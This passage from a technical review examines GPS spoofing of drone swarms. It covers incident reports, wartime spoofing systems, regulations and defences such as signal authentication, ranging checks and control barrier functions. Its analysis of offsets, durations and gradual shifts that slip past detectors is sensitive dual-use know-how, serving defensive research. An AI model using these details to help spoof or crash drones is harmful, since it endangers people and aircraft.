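The other two British cases had simpler causes. The AAIB's *UVify IFO 1 and UVify IFO 2* (2023) reports that several drones left their positions for about two seconds on New Year's Eve, probably because of a gust. Two of them then fell, possibly after hitting each other, and the rest finished the show. In the other case, near Bath, a few drones each left the formation twice. According to the AAIB's *Uvify Ifo* (2024), the operator traced this to a controller left switched on in storage.

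### One wrong position among 540 drones

The Durham incident comes closest to the simulated attack. The AAIB's *Uvify IFO* (2025) reports that vibration gave one drone a wrong estimate of its position and height. Its software computed that the drone was descending, so the drone applied power and climbed out of the formation. A spoofed target drone reacts the same way, by correcting an error that does not exist.

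The 540 drones were flying in an area about 50 metres across, as wide as the starting area Yao and colleagues used to simulate swarms of 5 to 15. The AAIB mentions no effect on the other 539 drones. Drones that kept formation by exchanging positions might have reacted, but each of these followed its own preplanned path. The incident supports the view that position errors do not spread between drones in preplanned shows, but it is only one case, and the affected drone happened to climb clear of its neighbours.

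The drone reached a height of 196 metres, outside its geofence (the boundary that the software enforces), before its motors cut out. It came down in a hedge 50 metres beyond the safety area. A geofence relies on the drone's position estimate, so it offers little protection when that estimate is wrong. The operator used a larger safety area until it had inspected its motors and found a software fix with the manufacturers.

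### The Sydney failure of 2026

On 25 May 2026, drones left their formation during the Vivid Sydney festival. *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* (The Nightly, 2026) reports that 83 crashed into the harbour and six came down on land or structures, including a bridge. Nobody was hurt, but the organisers cancelled the remaining shows.

City Hub's *Vivid Sydney Drone Shows Halted After Dozens Crash Into Harbour* quotes the organisers, who blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment". The operator, Skymagic, told LBC (2026) that some drones had made failsafe landings in response to "compromised positional accuracy". The online magazine Man of Many reports that Karen Jones, head of the state tourism agency, said there had been no deliberate interference.

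These statements do not establish which signal failed. Interference could have affected the satellite signals, or only the radio link that carries RTK corrections to the drones. Without corrections, the positions would be too inaccurate for close formation flight. The ATSB (2026) lists the accident under both collision with terrain and data link, which is consistent with a radio link failure but does not prove it. In May, the agency expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026.

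If the failsafe landings worked as Skymagic describes, the drones detected that their position data had become unreliable, which they might not have done if their GPS signals had been spoofed.

### Spoofing in war

Large-scale interference with satellite navigation is now routine in some regions, but figures for its effect on drones are scarce. *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale* (Cockfield, 2026) describes a recent surge but gives no numbers. The article draws on the work of Xona, which is developing stronger navigation signals and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

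Ukraine's Lima system is a clear example of GPS spoofing outside a test site. *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026), published by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report by Kim Barker and Oleksandra Mykolyshyn. The reporters saw the effect themselves while following a car near Kyiv, when its navigation system placed it in Lima, Peru, about 12,300 kilometres away.

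Lima's military success is harder to judge. The foundation writes that the system is apparently countering many of Russia's best weapons, including Oreshnik missiles, but warns in the same article that reporters make mistakes and governments spread misinformation in wartime. It also notes that Ukrainian forces do not run such interference constantly, because daily life in Ukraine depends on satellite navigation.

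In July 2026, Israel Aerospace Industries announced Hypnosis, a system specifically for use against large numbers of drones. According to Greenberg (2026), in *Israel's IAI unveils 'Hypnosis' system for confusing enemy drone swarms*, it uses mobile stations around a defended area to jam and spoof satellite navigation. All the article's information about what the system can do comes from the manufacturer, and Greenberg describes no trial or combat use.

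Both systems are meant to affect every receiver in an area, whereas the attack that Yao and colleagues simulated targets one drone in a swarm and keeps its false position within 10 metres of the true one. Operators of the wartime systems have no reason to keep the error that small. A drone that checks for impossible jumps would reject a position in Peru and fly on without GPS, much as if it had been jammed. Wartime spoofing therefore shows that attackers can falsify positions over large areas, but it is poor evidence that they can spoof a single drone in a swarm.

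### The public record of propagation

No publicly documented case shows that a spoofed drone caused a different drone to crash by reporting a false position.

The absence of reported incidents is weak evidence that swarms are safe, because few swarms in service appear to coordinate by exchanging positions. The large groups that fly regularly in public are light shows, which follow fixed paths. Greenberg writes that defence companies are working on swarms that attack autonomously, but the makers and users of such swarms have little reason to publish failures.

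A rare failure could also go unseen by chance. In the 2023 simulations by Yao and colleagues, random spoofing caused a collision in roughly one flight in 240. If 100 real swarms had each flown once with one member spoofed at random, and the risk were the same, there would still be about a 66% chance, or (239/240)¹⁰⁰, that the spoofing had caused no collisions.

If GPS spoofing caused a swarm crash, investigators might not recognise the cause. The target drone might land undamaged, and the spoofing might have ended well before the collision, as in the documented five-drone mission. The victim drone's wreck would look like the result of a gust or a badly tuned controller.

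The way investigators collect data adds to the difficulty. After the Orlando accident, the operator sent the NTSB memory cards from about 42 of the affected drones. After the Melbourne accident, the operator downloaded logs only from drones that had not been submerged. Either choice is sensible for a show, but for a swarm that exchanges positions, investigators would need logs from both the drones that crashed and those that didn't, including what each drone received from its neighbours. They could then compare the target drone's reported positions with an independent record, such as video.

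Operators can easily make it possible to reconstruct a spoofing incident by having every drone store the messages it receives and their arrival times. If one drone reports a sideways jump and its neighbours change course just afterwards, the operator can see that sequence in the logs even if no drone raised an alarm.

### Rules for flying several drones at once

The Orlando show flew under Part 107, the US federal rules for small drones, with a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration. Operators need a waiver because section 107.35 bars a pilot from flying more than one drone at a time. To get one, they must show that they can fly safely under the waiver's conditions. Part 107 itself has no rules for how a group of drones must respond when satellite navigation is lost or falsified, and it does not require a test of the whole group. Any such requirements are in the individual waivers.

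After the accident, the operator proposed more preparation time, an extra check by a senior pilot and more training. These measures address the missing launch file but would not help against a false GPS position.

In the European Union, drone shows and other flights beyond the low-risk category generally need authorisation from a national authority, which considers the operator's risk assessment. Operators usually do this assessment with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) method. It requires that no probable failure of the drone, or of an outside system supporting the flight, should take the drone out of its planned airspace. Satellite navigation is such a system, so operators have to plan for its loss, but spoofing is less clearly a "probable failure".

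This requirement protects people and aircraft outside the planned airspace, so two drones in a swarm could collide inside that airspace without breaching the requirement. SORA does not prescribe a test in which one drone gives the others a false position, but an authority could ask for one before approving a particular swarm.

The Melbourne case shows in more detail what one regulator required. Australia also requires special approval to fly several drones at once. The ATSB lists some of the conditions, including an exclusion zone, compliance with the operator's manual, and a suitable failsafe if a drone loses its data link. This partial list includes no condition about false positions. Pilots trained in steps from a single drone up to the whole group of 1,050, and the regulator checked them near the end. This tests whether a crew can manage a large show, but not how the group responds to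 a navigation fault.

A failsafe that protects one drone can endanger a swarm. The Melbourne drones could return to their launch site automatically, but the ATSB says ordering the whole swarm back at once would probably have caused many collisions, because the drones could not detect each other. In Orlando, the pilot let the remaining drones finish the show because he judged that stopping it would be more dangerous.

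*A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), by Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, argues that industry and regulators focus on preventing failures and say far less about what an aircraft should do after one. For a swarm, this includes what the other drones should do. If a drone detects a GPS fault and stops in mid-air, its neighbours need a rule for whether to keep using its last position, ignore it or give it more room. An operator could follow every rule described here without testing any of these responses.

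## Tests of defences

A false position can cause a crash only if the target drone's receiver accepts the signal, its navigation software accepts the position, its neighbours accept the report, and a victim drone's control algorithm turns that report into a dangerous command. Designers can try to stop the error at each step. In the simulations by Yao and colleagues, the dangerous offsets were only 5 or 10 metres and lasted on average 1.15 seconds under the potential-field algorithm and 8 to 10 seconds under the flocking algorithm. A defence for swarms therefore has to catch small errors and act within seconds.

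### Authenticating the satellite signal

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that navigation data came from a satellite. *From Testing to Operations*, by the EU's space programme agency (EUSPA), dates the start of public testing to November 2021 and the initial service to 24 July 2025. A year later, manufacturers worldwide were building OSNMA into commercial receivers, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

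OSNMA uses keys that become public after a delay:

1. Galileo broadcasts its navigation data with a short tag, computed from the data and a secret key.
2. Some time later, it broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver computes the tag itself and checks that the two match. It also checks the key against public material that it has stored.

A forger cannot compute a valid tag until the key is public, and by then it is too late for the receiver to accept the tag. The receiver needs a roughly correct clock to tell whether a tag arrived in time. *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) therefore lists extra synchronisation requirements for users.

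IALA, an international body for marine navigation aids, says that OSNMA makes spoofing easier to detect but does not prevent it or protect against jamming. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports a Finnish finding that strong jamming can degrade OSNMA.

For a small offset, the bigger problem is that OSNMA authenticates the signal's data, while the receiver computes its position from arrival times. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them, which ESA calls meaconing, so that authentic data arrives late. A delay of 17 billionths of a second adds 5 metres to a measured distance. OSNMA would make many forgeries harder, but it cannot guarantee that a drone's position is right to within 10 metres. It also covers only Galileo, so it does not protect a drone that uses only GPS.

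Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service is designed to authenticate signal arrival times. The satellites encrypt one component of their signal. The receiver records it and later uses a published file and an OSNMA key to determine when the genuine code arrived. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that receivers on Andøya and in the Netherlands computed positions from five satellites this way on 16 September 2026. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) calls this the first civil position with both data and ranging authenticated. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gives 2026 as the target for encrypting the component across the constellation.

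The current design authenticates the signal once every 30 seconds, with an added delay of up to a few seconds. If each check covers only an instant, a check would fall within an 8-second spoofing attack about 27% of the time and within a 1.15-second attack about 4% of the time. The service could detect a long attack, but most of the brief offsets in the simulations would start and end between two checks.

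### A receiver that removes false signals

Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues (2021), in *SemperFi*, describe a receiver that tries to recover the true position during spoofing. A GPS receiver finds a satellite's signal by sliding a copy of its code along the incoming signal until they match, which produces a peak. A false signal can add a second peak, and SemperFi then works as follows:

1. The drone stops, then flies a random series of turns for 10 to 20 seconds, tracking its movement with motion sensors alone.
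2. If the GPS track departs from the motion-sensor track by more than a threshold of 5 metres, the receiver must be following the false signal.
3. The receiver builds a copy of the false signal and subtracts it from the incoming one. It repeats this until the genuine signal is the stronger of the two.

Sathaye and colleagues tested the manoeuvres on real drones and in a simulator, and tested the signal removal on generated and recorded signals. In most scenarios, the recovered position was within 20 metres of the true one. In a test with a moving receiver, the average errors were 10.1 metres east and 2.6 metres north. Each subtraction took 5.2 seconds on the fastest of the small onboard computers, and a full recovery could need five subtractions.

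SemperFi would not stop an offset of 5 or 10 metres. By default, it starts the manoeuvre only when the peaks are more than 500 nanoseconds apart (150 metres of signal path), because reflections from buildings also produce peaks close together. An offset of 10 metres moves a peak by at most about 33 nanoseconds. The recovered position can also be as wrong as the spoofed one.

SemperFi's manoeuvre would be dangerous in a swarm because it has to take the drone at least 30 metres from where it started, and the drone's neighbours may be 16 metres away. SemperFi suits a single drone with enough open space to turn, when false signals are leading it far off course.

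### Comparing GPS with motion sensors

A drone's accelerometers and gyroscopes measure movement over a second or two very accurately. If the GPS position jumps 5 metres while they register no such movement, something is wrong. Ordinary GPS noise makes a small jump hard to recognise.

Take the invented filter from the section on flight tests, where the GPS reading normally differs from the predicted position with a standard deviation of 1.6 metres. Fifteen drones with five readings a second produce 9,000 readings in a two-minute flight. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent, an alarm threshold has these effects:

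| Alarm threshold | False alarms per flight | 5 m jump triggers alarm at first reading | 10 m jump triggers alarm at first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 m | 410 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 4.8 m | 24 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 6.4 m | 0.6 | 19% | 99% |
| 8.0 m | 0.005 | 3% | 89% |

With a threshold of 8 metres, the swarm has one false alarm in about 200 flights and catches most 10-metre jumps, but almost no 5-metre ones. A threshold low enough to catch most 5-metre jumps causes so many false alarms that the swarm is unusable. Real GPS errors include more large values than a normal distribution does, so false alarms would be more frequent than in the table.

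Averaging several readings reduces the noise, but ten readings take two seconds here, longer than the dangerous spoofing lasted under the potential-field algorithm. GPS errors also tend to persist from one reading to the next, which makes averaging less effective.

Harrison (2026), in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, describes a study at East Texas A&M University that used a public dataset of 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. The false position was fixed in some spoofed flights and changed over time in others. The researchers set aside 22 whole flights for testing and compared eight AI models, which looked for inconsistencies in speed, direction and elapsed time without using any GPS-related data.

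Models pretrained on other time-series data did best. Given ten consecutive readings, one of them, Chronos, scored 97.5% on a measure that balances the share of abnormal sequences detected against the share of alarms that were correct.

A score of 97.5% can still mean many false alarms. Suppose half the test sequences were abnormal, Chronos caught 97.5% of them, and 97.5% of its alarms were correct. It would then raise an alarm on 2.5% of normal sequences. At five readings a second, each drone produces 60 sequences of ten readings in a two-minute flight, so a swarm of 15 would have about 22 false alarms.

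Harrison does not give the size of the false offsets, so the result does not show how well the models detect an offset of 5 metres. The models ran on recordings, and running them in flight is a next step. Drones in a swarm constantly swerve to avoid each other, which a model trained on lone drones could mistake for spoofing. The model could also raise the alarm on a victim drone, which moves oddly even though its GPS is correct.

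Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated drones running the real ArduPilot flight software. A gradual shift in the spoofed position carried eight drones about 10 metres off course without setting off any of the software's built-in alarms. In separate runs, a purpose-built monitor detected every attack when applied afterwards to the navigation filter's records. It also raised an alarm in one of ten flights without spoofing. Ten flights are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the 95% interval runs from below 1% to about 45%.

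Motion sensors could catch a sudden 10-metre offset at a tolerable false-alarm rate, but they probably couldn't catch a 5-metre one quickly enough. The drone also needs a safe response. If it hovers at every alarm, each false alarm makes it a stationary obstacle in the swarm. Abima and colleagues identify the time between detecting an attack and responding effectively as a critical gap in swarm research.

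### Measuring the distance between drones

Two drones can measure how far apart they are without GPS by timing radio pulses between them. *GPS-Spoofing Attack Detection Mechanism for UAV Swarms* (Mykytyn et al., 2023) proposes using ultra-wideband radio, whose very short pulses allow precise timing. The system compares the measured distance between every pair of drones with the distance between their GPS positions, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

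Suppose four drones fly at the corners of a 16-metre square. A is at the lower left, B at the lower right, C at the upper left and D at the upper right. Spoofing shifts D's reported position 5 metres to the right:

| Pair | Measured distance | Distance from GPS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 16.0 m | 21.0 m | 5.0 m |
| A and D | 22.6 m | 26.4 m | 3.8 m |
| B and D | 16.0 m | 16.8 m | 0.8 m |
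| All other pairs | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 m |

Both large differences involve D, so D is probably the spoofed drone. The offset has little effect on the difference between B and D because it is at right angles to the line between them. A swarm therefore needs measurements from several directions.

This check has two advantages over motion sensors. Nearby receivers share much of their GPS error, so the difference between two positions is less noisy than either position. The mismatch also lasts as long as the spoofing does. When the target drone flies left to correct its supposed error, its reported position returns to the formation, but the measured distances show that the drone is in the wrong place.

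In simulations by Park and Yoo, a system that used measured distances reliably identified individual spoofed drones once the offset exceeded about 1.5 metres. The simulated GPS noise had a standard deviation of only 0.5 metres, and some drones had an independent position fix, such as a camera view of known landmarks. The limit would be higher with ordinary receivers, but the 5-metre offset that Yao and colleagues simulated leaves some margin. Distance measurement is therefore the most promising of the detectors for the offsets in their study, although the evidence comes from simulation.

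Checking reported positions against measured distances between drones can fail if the measurements come from too few drones. With only two drones, a mismatch does not reveal which one is wrong. With three, a false position could be the mirror image of the true one across the line through the other two, which leaves both distances unchanged. A constant offset in one drone's reported position is unlikely to match its measured distances to three neighbours that are not in a line. Malicious drones are harder to identify than a single spoofed drone because they can choose what they report, and Bi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* that reported positions and pairwise distances alone do not identify them.

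### Comparing GPS with radio signal strength

Drones without ultra-wideband radios could estimate distance from the strength of their ordinary radio links, since a signal weakens as it travels. *Graphic Neural Network based GPS Spoofing Detection for Cellular-Connected UAV swarm* (Dang, Karakoc and Jäntti, 2023) describes such a system for a swarm connected to a mobile-phone base station. A computer there builds two graphs, one with the distances between GPS positions and one with the signal loss on each radio link. A neural network scores how similar the graphs are, and a second network looks for suspicious changes over time.

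In simulations with ten drones, the system detected spoofing with over 90% accuracy. It compared a pair of graphs in less than 10 milliseconds, while the traditional method took 16 seconds.

The accuracy figure does not apply to an error in one drone. Dang and colleagues labelled a case as spoofing only if the average deviation across the swarm exceeded a tolerance of 10 to 30 metres. If one drone in ten is 10 metres off, the average deviation is 1 metre, so they would have labelled the swarm normal in the training data. In their example flights, spoofing moved the swarm's destination by about 141 metres.

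Signal strength is also too crude to detect small offsets. In free space, a signal weakens by 2.4 decibels when the distance increases from 16 to 21 metres, and by 0.7 decibels when it increases from 60 to 65 metres. A drone that tilts its antenna in a turn can cause changes of that size. Checking signal strength may be useful against an attack that scatters a swarm, but it would probably miss the offsets in the fuzzing studies.

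### Can Byzantine methods help?

Yao and colleagues are right that Byzantine agreement alone cannot help, because the drones already agree on the target drone's false position.

Measured distances give each neighbour its own evidence about where the target drone is. The neighbours then vote on whether the target's reported position fits their measurements, not on the report itself. Three neighbours that are not in a line can also calculate the target's true position and use that instead of the false one. Byzantine methods then become useful when some neighbours are wrong too.

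In simulations, Park and Yoo placed a swarm on the map using reference drones that had independent position fixes. When a quarter of the reference drones gave false positions, an ordinary best fit had an error of 5.4 metres. A method that looks for the largest consistent group reduced the error to 0.76 metres. When half gave false positions, the second method did no better than the first, because correct positions were no longer in the majority.

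Barbeau, Garcia-Alfaro and Kranakis (2019), in *Geocaching-inspired Resilient Path Planning for Drone Swarms*, apply a similar limit to navigation. At the start, no drone has the route or the destination. The drones combine their information to work out one waypoint at a time. Barbeau and colleagues show that the correct drones follow the path as long as the number of faulty drones *f* satisfies

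*f* < (*n* − *d*)/2

where *n* is the number of drones and *d* is the number of dimensions, two or three.

One way to understand the limit is to treat each drone's distance as a vote for every point at that distance from it. In two dimensions, the distances to two drones leave two possible points, so a wrong point may match two correct drones by coincidence, as well as all *f* faulty ones. The right point matches all *n* − *f* correct drones, so it wins if *n* − *f* > *f* + 2, which is the same condition. In a swarm of five, the right point wins by four votes to at most three if one drone is faulty, but may lose by three votes to four if two are.

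| Drones | Faulty drones tolerated in two dimensions | In three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 6 | 5 |

Barbeau and colleagues tested the algorithm in network simulations that included jamming and spoofing. The algorithm would protect the route against one spoofed drone in most swarms, but its guarantee does not cover the spacing between drones. A victim drone could have the right waypoint and still swerve into a tower because its control algorithm responds to a neighbour's false position.

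### When the whole swarm shifts together

If spoofing moves every drone's position by the same amount, the distances between them stay correct, so comparing distances cannot detect it. In Park and Yoo's simulations, one detector that compares distances flagged only 1.7% of gradual common shifts. A swarm can correct such a shift if some of its drones have an outside reference. When four of eight simulated drones had one, the swarm recovered the positions of the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres, although GPS was wrong by 10.1 metres.

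Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, instead look for traces of a nearby transmitter. Satellite signals reach a small swarm as almost flat waves, whereas signals from a transmitter a few kilometres away arrive as curved waves. At a distance *q* from the swarm's centre, the curvature adds *q*²/(2*D*) to the signal's path, where *D* is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, the added path is about 20 centimetres.

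In straight flight, a simulated swarm of 16 drones detected the curve in 13% to 60% of ten-second periods. When the swarm turned in formation and had precise speed measurements, it detected the curve in every period. An earlier countermeasure detected at most 5%.

This method would not stop spoofing aimed at a single drone, a case Park and Yoo exclude. They infer that if the drones are tens of metres apart, sending each one a separate signal would require a transmitter within tens of metres of it. This is another reason to doubt that a distant attacker could easily carry out the attack Yao and colleagues simulated.

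### Changing the control algorithm

A victim drone's own position is correct, so it has the information it needs to avoid a tower even when a neighbour's position is false. A better control algorithm could prevent the crash without detecting the spoofing, and it would also protect against faulty receivers.

The simplest change is to plan routes with more clearance. In the 2022 poster by Yao and colleagues, extra clearance made collisions much rarer but did not prevent them all. On open ground, it lengthens the route only slightly. Bending a 233.5-metre route to pass 5 metres further from an obstacle at its midpoint adds about 0.2 metres. Taking a swarm 50 metres wide around one side of the obstacle, with its centre 30 metres off the direct line, adds about 8 metres, or 4 seconds at 2 m/s. A narrow street may not have room for either detour.

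Yao and colleagues also recommend accounting for sensor noise when tuning the weights of the goals. One option is to cap the formation pull. In the earlier worked example, the obstacle pushed the victim away at 1.0 m/s, while a 10-metre offset pulled it towards the obstacle at 2.2 m/s. Capping the total pull from all neighbours at 0.5 m/s would keep the victim moving away whatever the offset. It would also loosen the formation, because a drone 10 metres out of place would need at least 20 seconds to return. Flying more slowly gives the drones more time to react, but the 80% speed cut that prevented most failures in the Swarmbug study would make a mission take about five times as long.

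A stronger change is a limit that no other goal can override. Engineers call one common form a control barrier function. It restricts how fast a drone may approach an obstacle:

approach speed ≤ *k*·(distance − safety margin)

With *k* = 0.5 per second and a margin of 0.5 metres, a drone 2.5 metres from a tower may approach it at no more than 1.0 m/s. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 1.5 metres and to zero at 0.5 metres. The algorithm computes the command from all its goals as usual, then changes it as little as possible to satisfy the limit. A false position can still pull the victim towards the tower, but the limit prevents a collision if the victim can brake as required and its own position estimate is accurate enough.

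Giving collision avoidance a high priority is weaker than setting a firm limit on how close drones may get. The potential-field algorithm gives avoidance a high priority, yet Yao and colleagues found that victim drones using it could still hit each other. Since both drones had correct positions, a firm limit could have made a moving drone stop before it hit a stationary one, though the result might then be a standstill. When many drones are close together, the limits can conflict, so that no velocity satisfies them all.

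A limit also needs correct distances. If it uses the target drone's false position, the victim may keep 5 metres away from the wrong place. The algorithm can allow for this error by assuming that every neighbour could be up to *e* metres closer than it reports. Suppose *e* is 5 metres and the formation pull normally begins at a separation of 15 metres. A target drone that is 16 metres away but reports 21 metres then exerts the correct pull for 16 metres. Without spoofing, however, the pull begins only at 20 metres, so the formation can spread. If the drones also increase their normal spacing from 16 to 21 metres to leave room for the error, the swarm covers about 1.7 times the area.

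Swarms with ultra-wideband radios could avoid much of this drawback by using the measured distances directly in their control formulas. In both algorithms that Yao and colleagues tested, the strength of a push or pull depends on distance, so GPS would supply only its direction. For two drones 16 metres apart, a 5-metre offset along the line between them would have no effect, while one at right angles would turn the push or pull by about 17 degrees without making it stronger. A designer could test this change in the existing simulations.

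### Repairing a flaw and testing again

Jung and colleagues used SwarmFlawFinder to find flaws in Adaptive Swarm, repaired them and ran the tool again, but those flaws involved an intruder drone rather than GPS spoofing. Yao and colleagues suggest retuning vulnerable missions but do not report testing a repaired algorithm against GPS spoofing.

For swarm propagation vulnerabilities, the cycle could run like this:

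1. Generate 200 missions with random starting positions. Use 100 to develop the repair and keep the other 100 for the final test.
2. Fuzz the first 100 and save every collision and standstill, including the target drone, victim drone, direction, start time and duration.
3. Replay each case while recording every term of the victim's command. This shows whether formation pull, weak repulsion or some other term caused the failure.
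4. Change one thing, such as the cap on the pull, and replay the saved cases.
5. If they pass, run the whole fuzzer again on the same missions.
6. Test the final version on the 100 unused missions. Compare flight time, spacing and standstills with those of the original algorithm, both with and without spoofing.

Replaying the saved cases is quick but not sufficient, because a repair may only change which timings are dangerous. For example, 12 seconds of spoofing may become harmless while 14 seconds now causes a collision. Testing on the unused missions can reveal a repair that works only for the starting positions the designer used to tune it.

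SwarmFuzzBinary takes about 80 minutes per mission, so 100 missions take five to six days on one simulator, or less than seven hours on 20. Testing a repaired swarm may take longer, because the fuzzer stops early only when it finds a collision. If it finds no failures in the 100 unused missions, the share of all such missions in which it could find one is probably below 3%.

The true share of vulnerable missions could be higher than fuzzing shows, because a repair can stop a fuzzer from finding vulnerabilities without removing them. SwarmFuzzGraph, for example, missed every vulnerability in the potential-field algorithm. A designer should therefore retest with both fuzzers and, on a few missions, also sweep through spoofing start times and durations, which does not depend on either fuzzer's assumptions.
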